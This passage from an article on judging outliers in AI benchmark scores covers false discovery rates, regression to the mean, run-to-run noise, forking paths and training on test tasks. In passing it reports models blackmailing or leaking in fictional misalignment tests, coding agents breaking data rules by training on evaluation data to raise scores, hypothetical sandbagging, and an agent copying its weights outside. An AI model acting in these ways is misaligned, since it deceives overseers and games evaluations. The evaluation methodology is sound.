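False discovery rate control allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged results to an acceptable level, q. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × q, and flags the first k results.

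Suppose that ten residuals have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the other five above 0.1. With q = 5%, the first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the analyst flags four results. Bonferroni would apply the limit of 0.005 to all ten and flag only one. The advantage of controlling the false discovery rate grows with the number of real anomalies, because each one raises the limit for the next.

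### Regression to the mean

A residual that passes a threshold will usually be smaller the next time someone measures it. Suppose that each residual is the sum of a lasting difference L, which stays the same, and noise N, which is new each time:

first residual = L + N₁

second residual = L + N₂

If L has a standard deviation of 6 points across models and N has one of 8, the variance of a residual is 36 + 64 = 100. Only L is common to the two measurements, so their covariance is 36. The best linear prediction of the second residual is the first one multiplied by the covariance over the variance:

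expected second residual = 36/100 × first residual

A residual of 13 points should therefore shrink to about 4.7 on average when the measurement is repeated. The second result will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, so it has about a 19% chance of reaching 13 again.

Regression to the mean can make a useless repair look effective. If a developer picks a model 13 points below trend, changes something irrelevant and tests it again, the residual will shrink on average from −13 to −4.7. The developer would see a gain of more than 8 points and might apply the same change to other models.

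What counts as noise depends on what changes between measurements. If evaluators gave Model M 200 new questions with the same harness and provider, only the sample of questions would differ. Question sampling accounts for about 12% of the variance, so Model M's residual of 13.4 should be about 11.8 on the new questions. A noise figure of 8 points makes more sense when another organisation repeats the test with its own harness, settings and provider. The residual should then shrink much further, although the causes of the difference may be identifiable.

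### The best of ten results

Choosing the highest of several results has a similar effect. Suppose that ten versions of a model are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The chance that one score is less than z standard deviations above the true mean is Φ(z), so the chance that all ten are is Φ(z)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(z) = 0.933, or z = 1.50, so the best score has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. On average it is 1.54 standard deviations too high, which is about 12 points when the noise has a standard deviation of 8 points.

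*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post, quotes a textbook's estimate that the option that scores best is overrated by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options and about 2 when there are 30. A developer who tested 27 equally good variants on LMArena and published the highest score would therefore overstate the model's performance by almost two standard deviations on average.

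*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a study of business decisions, gave the bias its name. The bias is largest when all the options are equally good. It shrinks as their true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation confirms, because the option that looks best then tends to be the best.

According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the estimate is too optimistic, but the choice itself is not the problem. That holds when all the estimates are about equally noisy. A commenter on the earlier post describes ten boxes of coins, one with a reliable estimate of 50 coins and nine with very noisy estimates, the highest of which is 60. All nine actually contain 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the estimate of 60 gets a worse box. In a benchmark table, models with few scores are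 like the boxes with noisy estimates.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge before ranking the options. Multiplying by 0.36, as above, is a simple case that uses the trend as the prior. The factor is small for a model with only one noisy score and close to 1 for a model with many consistent results.

### How much scores vary between identical runs

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise in a test score. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently on different tries. Data noise arises because the test contains one set of questions and not another equally good set. The two variances add up to the score's total variance, which is p(1 − p)/N for a test with N right-or-wrong questions and a success rate of p. Rerunning the same test reveals only the prediction noise.

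In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, each at its usual temperature and at zero, ten times per combination. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, because the serving software still introduces tiny numerical differences. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

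The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points compares extremes, so it overstates the usual difference. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and two single runs of a typical combination would differ by about 1.6 points. A difference of that size makes a reported gain of 2 points doubtful, but it is far too small to put a model 13 points off the trend.

Repeat runs also understate the total noise. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Sida Wang's formula gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points. Because variances add, this implies another 1.5 points of noise from the choice of tasks, which rerunning the same tasks would not show.

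Much of the data noise cancels when an analyst compares two models on the same questions, since the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Sida Wang found that prediction noise then usually exceeds the remaining data noise, and repeated runs can average it away. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two models scoring near 50% falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

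Scores vary less between runs on tests that only require an answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, repeated every benchmark three times, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The exceptions were mostly small tests, such as one with 100 questions.

An agent's results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than its average score does. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on a set of coding scenarios, and the model's quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But on 16 of the 32 scenario variants, the model passed formal verification in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

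*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) finds that stability also depends on task difficulty and model capability. It suggests that evaluators report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences rather than from variation between repeated runs. In the regression example above, that share is 0.36.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) report the most detailed measurements for one task in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and measured the result by its AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of the six pairings of three agents and two models 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the average AUC of the pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. This spread of 0.0095 was smaller than the typical standard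 deviation within one pairing, which was 0.0107.

With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings on the same model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. To size such comparisons, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use an approximation for the number of runs each pairing needs:

runs = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The widest gap between two agents on one of the models was 0.0039, with a standard deviation of 0.0104, so detecting it would take about 113 runs of each. In another experiment, a larger model from the same family did better by 0.0091 on average, a difference of 7.1 standard errors. If each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have done better 28% of the time. These results come from a single task, and an average over hundreds of tasks varies much less. But evaluators often test dangerous or expensive behaviours on a handful of tasks, where one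 unlucky run can make a model look anomalous.

### How explanations overfit

An analyst can easily find something that a few outliers have in common, because models differ in many ways, including size, developer, licence, context length, release month and architecture. If an analyst tests 20 irrelevant and independent features at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to explain the outliers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

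Informal comparison is worse. Suppose a panel of 18 models has three outliers, and the analyst looks for any feature that all three have or all three lack. If half the panel has a given feature, the three outliers will match on it by chance 21% of the time. Among 20 such features, about four will fit, and the chance that none does is 1%. The analyst can then pick the most plausible of the four and write a convincing explanation of the outliers.

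Combining features makes the problem harder to see. In a least-squares fit to n models, p irrelevant features explain on average p/(n − 1) of the variance. Five irrelevant features would explain 29% of the variance among 18 models, and ten would explain 59%. On new models, the same equation would usually be less accurate than predicting the average for every model.

Some residuals that persist across reruns may also have no main cause. Suppose ten unrelated influences on a score, such as the answer format or the mix of languages in training, each add or subtract 3 points with equal probability. A model with seven of them in its favour would be 12 points above trend, and about 17% of models would be at least that high. Researchers doing a case study of that model would find seven real causes, but none would explain more than a small part of the residual or help much in explaining the next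 outlier.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that an analyst who runs a single test can overfit, just like one who tests 20 features, if different data would have led to a different test. They write the result of a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude. The p-value is valid if the analyst fixes φ in advance. In practice φ often depends on the data, so the result is T(y; φ(y)), and the p-value doesn't account for the tests the analyst would have run on different data.

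One of their examples is a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers measured arm circumference and found no overall link, only one that depended on social class. Among the American participants, even this link was not significant on the scale used for the Danish participants, but it became significant after the researchers dropped two questions as unreliable. Gelman and Loken accept that each decision may have been sensible, but argue that other data would have led to other sensible decisions, some of which would also have produced a publishable result.

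An evaluator could easily do the same with an outlier. Suppose Model D's low coding score led the evaluator to suspect weak long-context training. If other models with weak long-context training also scored low, that would support the idea. If they didn't, the evaluator might look only at reasoning models, or drop two coding tasks with unreliable scoring. Each step is defensible, and the evaluator may honestly report having run one test.

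Counting the analyses doesn't solve this because, as Gelman (2016) points out, a valid p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with different data, and a list of completed tests doesn't show that. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that multiplicity matters much less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. A 50-point drop on a 2,000-question test, for example, needs no correction. Forking paths are a greater danger with moderate residuals and small panels, which are common in safety evaluation.

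### An apparent trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues report several of these problems in their own safety-benchmark audit. In the early results for seven models (a correlation of −0.64), those that were better at recognising harmless agent runs in R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks in AgentHarm. A reader could easily explain this as a trade-off between caution and discernment and treat any model that did well on both as a remarkable exception.

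As described earlier, the trade-off vanished with 18 models (a correlation of +0.02), and a quarter of random seven-model draws had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what two unrelated rankings of seven models would produce. The original correlation of −0.64 has a p-value of about 0.12, so the trade-off was never statistically significant.

Other correlations in the audit changed as the panel grew. Higher scores always mean safer or more capable models, and the last row adjusts for capability.

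| Measures compared | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmless runs and refusing harmful tasks | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18) |
| Recognising harmless runs and general knowledge (MMLU) | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |
| Recognising harmless runs and avoiding blackmail or leaks | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |

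Four of the five correlations moved towards zero, as regression to the mean predicts when correlations are noticed because they are large. The fifth started near zero. Chance is a poor explanation for the +0.85, which would occur less than once in 100 times among nine unrelated models. Probably either the first nine models were unrepresentative or the measurements changed, since Wang and colleagues replaced developers' published MMLU scores with their own.

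The third row concerns misalignment tests, in which a model in a fictional scenario can blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). The researchers then added models in two stages, and the correlation was +0.54 among the first six and +0.01 among the next 13. Before the second stage, they predicted that the pooled correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its 95% interval would exclude −0.44. The pooled correlation was −0.16, within the predicted range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to +0.22 and so included −0.44.

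The estimated change in the correlation was +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so the data do not show that the correlation changed. They don't establish the original relationship either, because the interval for the first 21 models included zero. Changes in the mix of developers don't seem to explain the difference, since random sets of 21 models with the original mix gave a median of −0.17.

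The results also depended on the choice of metric. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe runs that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models scored. On one panel of 18 models, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail or leaks was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by the share of harmless runs labelled correctly, and −0.46 when it was scored by the share of unsafe runs caught. Neither correlation was significant, but an analyst could have built an explanation around either one.

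Differences between developers were larger. Wang and colleagues compared 33 models from seven developers after adjusting for capability. Which developer made a model accounted for 51% of the variation in misalignment scores and 67% in resistance to jailbreaks, compared with about 19% expected by chance. With a stricter measure that allows for the number of groups, the effect sizes were 0.34 and 0.57. Leaving out any one developer never reduced them below 0.27 and 0.41, respectively.

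Within each developer's models, however, the relationship between capability and safety followed no consistent pattern.

| Developer | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |

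Mistral's correlation of −1.00 may be due to chance. It is based on four models, which would line up perfectly in one direction or the other 1 time in 12 by chance. The table has six correlations based on four models each. If they were independent, the chance of at least one perfect value would be about 40%.

One association held up better. Models that refused harmful tasks in AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, with an adjusted correlation of +0.72 among 19 models and a p-value of 0.0005. This was the smallest of nine p-values and is well below the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/9 = 0.0056. Wang and colleagues still don't claim that it survives a correction, because they designed later comparisons after seeing the results of earlier ones. When they resampled whole developers, the interval was +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests also measure compliance with harmful requests, so a correlation between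 them is expected.

The researchers list many other limits. They ran each model once per benchmark and did not control which provider answered. They adjusted only for static knowledge, so a difference in agent skills could look like a difference in safety. AgentHarm counts a failed harmful attempt as safe, and the two halves of the misalignment test agree only moderately. Their prediction notes have no independent timestamp, so the researchers call all the analyses exploratory. They also say the comparison between developers describes these models and does not show that the developer caused the difference.

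Chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain why the trade-off vanished, since random halves of the questions in each of the larger tests ranked the models almost identically. The result was unstable because it depended on which models were included, and rerunning the tests or making them longer would not reveal this.

### What strict thresholds miss

The argument for treating outliers as noise is much weaker when a rare result would matter a great deal. At the Bonferroni threshold of 4.1 standard deviations, an analyst would miss a real 30-point fault 87% of the time. That may be acceptable when ranking models by maths ability, but not when the fault makes a deployed system answer dangerous requests. The threshold for a second look should depend on how much harm a missed fault would do. If a missed fault would do 1,000 times as much damage as an unnecessary check, a check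 is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 0.1%. A public claim that a model is anomalous needs much stronger evidence than a decision to check it.

An analyst who dismissed the extreme results in the flight-delay experiment as luck could have missed rule-breaking. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that these ten runs included the seven highest scores. The best reached 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best run that followed the rules. Removing the ten hardly changed the spread between the six averages, so someone interested only in averages could have ignored them.

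A strict threshold would have caught the worst of these. Given the usual scatter between rule-abiding runs, the Bonferroni limit for 312 runs is an AUC of about 0.78, and all five runs that trained on the evaluation data exceeded it. But three of the ten rule-breaking runs scored within or below the range of the rule-abiding ones, so no threshold on the score would have caught them. The researchers found them by checking the code from every run.

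A significance test is the wrong tool for some safety questions. If the logs show that an agent copied its weights to an outside server once in 1,000 runs, the event's low frequency doesn't make it a false alarm. Statistics can help estimate how often it would happen again.

The formula for regression to the mean suits moderate outliers better than extreme ones. It assumes that both the lasting differences and the noise are normally distributed, so it shrinks a residual of 50 points by the same proportion as one of 5. If a few scores contain large faults, very large residuals come mostly from those faults and will shrink much less than the formula predicts.

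Statisticians disagree about how much correction is needed. In 2012, Gelman and two colleagues published "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons". In a 2014 post, Gelman called it a horrible irony that he now spent so much time worrying about them. An analyst can more easily reconcile the two positions by shrinking every residual towards the trend and reporting its uncertainty, which removes much of the exaggeration without dividing results into real and unreal.

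The false-alarm counts above treat the residuals as independent, but models from one developer often share data, methods and faults. The expected number of false alarms stays at 60, but they cluster, so one table may have far more false alarms than another. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but becomes stricter than necessary. If the 1,324 residuals behaved like 179 independent ones, one per model, a threshold of 3.6 standard deviations would be enough.

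Testing scores one at a time can also miss a fault shared by a whole family of models. Suppose five models from one developer each score 1.5 standard deviations below trend on a safety test. None of them would be flagged as an outlier, even at the loosest threshold. But if the scatter around the trend were independent from model to model, their average would be 1.5 × √5, or 3.4, standard errors below the trend, which is strong evidence that the family differs from the rest of the panel.

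It is much weaker evidence about the cause. If all five models used the same training method, an analyst could not count them as five confirmations that the method lowers safety, because they also share everything else the developer does. When n related results have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the five models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

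## Tests that separate the explanations

A missing dimension, a faulty measurement, a genuine exception and noise can all put a model 13 points above the trend, so an evaluator can't identify the cause from the residual alone. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator can ask whether there is a stable trend to depart from, whether the departure repeats, whether the proposed explanation predicts a result that wasn't used to form it, and whether changing the supposed cause removes the departure.

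### Is there a stable trend?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined how performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as models got better at predicting ordinary text. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, followed no trend, was very noisy, or stayed flat and then jumped.

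The meaning of an outlier depends on how scores on the task change across models. If scores jump suddenly, the first model past the jump looks exceptional, but later models will probably score similarly. If scores show no trend, an analyst can only compare the model's score with the spread of the other models' scores.

The shape of a trend also depends on how researchers run the study. Two research groups tested ten of the same tasks and found visibly different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores improved steadily while the other's changed direction. The groups had formatted the task differently, and one offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, one group saw no trend because its models were too alike in their ability to predict text.

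The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments that used text prediction to forecast task scores, and Lourie and colleagues warn that the two projects they drew on may share unknown biases. Trends in general capability seem steadier, judging by Ho and colleagues' fit. An evaluator can test whether a trend holds for a particular benchmark by using it to predict the scores of models left out of the fit.

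Even with a stable trend, the size of a residual depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no natural unit. Benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The ECI assumes an S-shaped curve to convert capability into an expected score, and that curve determines the size of the intervals on its scale. Lewis points out that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the same kind of data about as well (R² of 0.868, versus 0.864 for the S-shaped curve).

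Suppose a model is three units above a benchmark's difficulty. Its expected score is 95% on the S-shaped curve and 100% on a straight line that rises 20 points per unit and stops at 100%. If the model scores 97%, it is 2 points above the curve and 3 points below the line.

The choice of scale can also change which of two models looks more unusual. For example, one model might score 60% against an expected 50%, and another 99% against an expected 94%. The first has the larger residual in percentage points, but the second's is more than four times as large in log-odds, the units of the S-shaped curve. On a 200-question test, both scores are about three standard errors above expectation. Both departures are therefore probably real, but the standard errors can't show which model's capability is further above what was expected.

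Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the ECI because it changes the gaps between particular models more than the overall picture. The choice matters more in a search for outliers, which depends on those gaps. He worries more that the mix of benchmarks changes over time. If a table gains many hard coding tests, a model that is good at coding will rise above the earlier trend partly because the index now gives coding more weight. He suspects that a similar shift towards reasoning tests contributed to the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

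One precaution is to calculate the residual on two reasonable scales and with a fixed set of benchmarks, and to be wary of any anomaly that appears in only one version. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* also suggests comparing sample outputs side by side to judge how much better one model is than another.

### Does the departure repeat?

A second measurement is most useful when it differs from the first in only one way. The table shows what an evaluator should expect if only one explanation applies.

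| Explanation | Same questions, new run | New questions of the same kind | Original questions, another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ability the trend leaves out | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| A genuine exception | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Memorised questions | Repeats | Disappears | Repeats |
| A fault in the harness | Repeats | Repeats | Disappears |
| Lucky choice of questions | Repeats | Mostly disappears | Repeats |
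| Noise between runs | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |

Model M scored 78% on 200 questions, against an expected 64.6%. On a rerun with the same questions and harness, it scored 77%. The evaluator then wrote 200 new questions and confirmed that other models scored about the same on them as on the originals. Model M scored 67% on the new questions.

The standard error of the difference between the two question sets is:

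√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 200) = 0.044

The 11-point drop is therefore about 2.5 standard errors. If Model M were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 75 comparisons. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the drop either, since the earlier calculation predicted a fall of less than 2 points from a change of questions.

The rerun makes noise between runs an unlikely explanation. The fresh questions make an unusual ability in Model M less likely, because such an ability should have helped with them too. Model M scored 67% on them, only 2.4 points above what its general capability predicts, which is less than one standard error. A general fault in the harness is unlikely for the same reason, but a fault confined to the original questions, such as a file that exposes the answers, is still possible.

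Memorisation fits all three results. If Model M gets 67% of unfamiliar questions right, it would need to have memorised a third of the original set, or about 67 questions, to reach 78%.

A lucky choice of questions would produce the same pattern, and the evaluator can't rule it out completely. The original result was four standard errors above expectation, but the evaluator may have picked it from 1,324 scores. If every score came from a 200-question test, luck with the questions would produce at least one residual that large in about one in ten tables of this size.

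Changing the numbers in the original questions, as in the GSM8K study described earlier, would help separate these two explanations. A model that memorised the answers should do worse, while a model that happened to suit the questions should do about as well as before.

Researchers now have little reason to study Model M as a case of exceptional ability. Its training data would be a better subject, if the developer is willing to discuss it.

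### Does the explanation predict anything new?

Any explanation of an outlier, including an added dimension, has to predict new results, and the evaluator should write the prediction down before running the test.

If a model's high score on SWE-bench reflects better coding in general, the model should also improve on other coding tests. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) checked this with publicly released models that had extra training for SWE-bench, and with further models trained for the study. The gains mostly did not carry over to LiveCodeBench or to a set of tasks based on Django, a web framework. Some of the released models, including OpenHands-LM-32B, did worse than their base models on several tests because they no longer followed instructions.

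For these models, general coding ability is a poor explanation of a high SWE-bench score. But the paper also notes that much stronger models tend to outperform weaker ones on most coding tests. Benchmarks can therefore distinguish between a small model and a frontier one more reliably than between two models with similar scores, and judging a moderate outlier requires the second kind of comparison.

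When a benchmark score fails to predict how a model does on another task, the failure is informative about that model only if the prediction usually works for other models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how models rank on commonsense benchmarks and on practical tasks that commonsense should help with. Models typically moved six or seven places between the two rankings. An evaluator therefore learns little about a model that excels on one of these benchmarks but is ordinary on a practical task, because many others do the same.

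A failed prediction counts for more when the two tests are strongly correlated. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above average on one test and average on another. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, its expected score on the second test is 0.6 standard deviations above average, so an average score is well within the normal spread. If the correlation is 0.9, the expected score is 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the actual score falls short by about four times the usual prediction error.

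Researchers can also find out what an explanation predicts by creating a model for which they know it is true. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a test's questions, which raised its score on that test from 50% to 82%. The researchers then had models debate the answers, with one defending an answer and the other questioning it. The trained model won 46% of debates against the original version (two equal models would each win half). Against the much stronger DeepSeek V3, it won 16%, compared with 17% before training.

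A model that has memorised a test can score far higher on it without doing any better in a debate about the same questions. It is less safe to infer memorisation from a high test score and poor debate results. Training on the test also cut the model's win rate as questioner against DeepSeek V3 from 12% to 6%, which suggests that it damaged other skills. A model that had not memorised the test but was good only at the test's original format might do equally badly in debates.

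### Does changing the supposed cause remove the departure?

This test can be easy to run on a deployment, as Microsoft's fix to its Azure service showed. Changing a model's training takes much more work.

The most thorough example is *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The researchers suspected that the newer models had had more practice with the kinds of task in the tests, such as multiple-choice questions. This differs from contamination, because a model can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the test.

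To measure the newer models' lead, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the compute used in pre-training, c is the log compute at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones at equal compute. This difference was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

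Developers rarely disclose how much they trained a model on test-like tasks, so the researchers couldn't adjust for it directly. They gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared on both tests.

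The researchers also tried to create the lead themselves by giving task practice to copies of the older models. The copies gained a lead of about the same size over the originals, but the lead disappeared when both groups received further practice. The last column of the table gives the size of the remaining difference, whichever group was ahead.

| Comparison | Lead before equal practice (points) | Difference after (points) |
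|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Practised copies and originals, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Practised copies and originals, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Newer and older models, MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Changing the format of a test had a similar effect. ARC and HellaSwag normally don't list the possible answers. The evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When they removed the options from MMLU, the lead on that test fell to 0.8 points. Memorised questions can't easily explain a lead that depends on the format.

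After the extra practice, scores still rose strongly with compute, which accounted for 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The practice therefore didn't hide real differences by pushing all the models towards the same score.

The causal conclusion assumes that practice after pre-training has much the same effect as practice during it, and that the models got enough extra practice that more would make no difference. The researchers offer evidence for both assumptions. They also estimate how much of the newer models' lead has a cause other than practice. For GSM8K, the estimate is zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data don't rule out a real advantage of up to about 6 points.

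On MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, newer models kept a significant lead after the practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice suited these tests less well. For example, MMLU Pro questions have ten possible answers, while most of the practice questions had four. This is plausible, but a real improvement in the newer models would also explain the lead.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, giving 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. NQ-Open, a question-answering test, had looked like an outlier, with an average agreement of 0.23 with the other benchmarks. After equal practice, this rose to 0.74.

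After the practice, a single component accounted for 86% of the variance in the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* calls it inconsistent to claim that models have only one to three underlying abilities while also describing their abilities as jagged. Both claims could be true if models had practised for different tests, because models with one main underlying ability would then still have jagged scores. However, the 24 benchmarks may favour this conclusion, because the researchers left out six on which practice had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

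In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) addressed the problem that the result of equal practice can depend on the practice material. One small maths model's score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset they chose. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question with reinforcement learning, then train it on the test questions without the correct answers, rewarding each response that matches the model's own most common answer to that question.

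One test gives models equal practice before comparing them. Researchers applied it to a 7-billion-parameter maths model and to versions of it that others had trained to reason. In published scores, those versions led the base model by 27 points on average, though some of that gap may reflect differences in evaluation harness, because the scores came from several papers. After equal practice, the average lead nearly disappeared. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, remained ahead, so its lead is more likely to reflect a real difference in ability.

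These studies cover fairly small models with public weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest closed models. Testing after equal practice also measures what a model could do with preparation, while an ordinary test measures the model as released. Customers who use the model as released benefit from whatever practice the developer has already given it.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 2% of models sandbag, and that an evaluator has a test that catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of honest models. These error rates are similar to those of the person-fit audit described earlier. The 2% is an assumption, as nobody knows the true figure. Among 1,000 models:

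| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags are correct, so an evaluator who publicly accused every flagged developer would be wrong about six times out of seven. The test is still useful, because the probability that a model is sandbagging rises from 2% to 14% if it is flagged and falls below 0.5% if it is not.

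A recheck is easier to justify. Rechecking all 114 models would take about seven rechecks for each real case, which is a small effort if a model might be hiding a dangerous capability.

If the recheck is as accurate as the first audit and its errors are independent, 12.8 of the 16 sandbagging models and 9.8 of the 98 honest ones would be flagged again on average. About 57% of the models flagged twice would therefore be sandbagging. A third flag would raise this to 91%, and a fourth to 99%. Repeating the same audit on the same questions would not give this improvement, because whatever caused the first false alarm, such as a lenient automatic judge, would probably cause another. The recheck should use different questions and a different scoring method, or remove the suspected trigger for the behaviour.

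Even a reliable finding may not justify an accusation. Model M may have memorised a third of its test questions because they were on a public website that its developer copied without checking, and the scores can't show whether the developer knew the questions were there.

### What to report

A report of an anomaly should give other people enough detail to repeat the measurement and to disagree with the explanation. It should state:

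- which deployment the evaluator tested, with the provider, date, settings, system prompt and harness
- which panel and trend supply the expected score, and whether the suspect model was part of the fit
- the residual, compared with both the error from the choice of questions and the usual error of the trend, and whether it remains large on another reasonable scale
- how many models and tests the evaluator searched before choosing this result
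- what happened on new runs, new questions and another harness, including any of these checks that nobody has done
- which explanations the evaluator considered, what each one predicted before the follow-up tests, and which of them the results have not ruled out
- what action the evidence justifies. For Model M, the evaluator has good reason to warn readers that the 78% probably overstates its performance on new questions, and to try altered questions and a second harness next, but no grounds for saying that the developer cheated.
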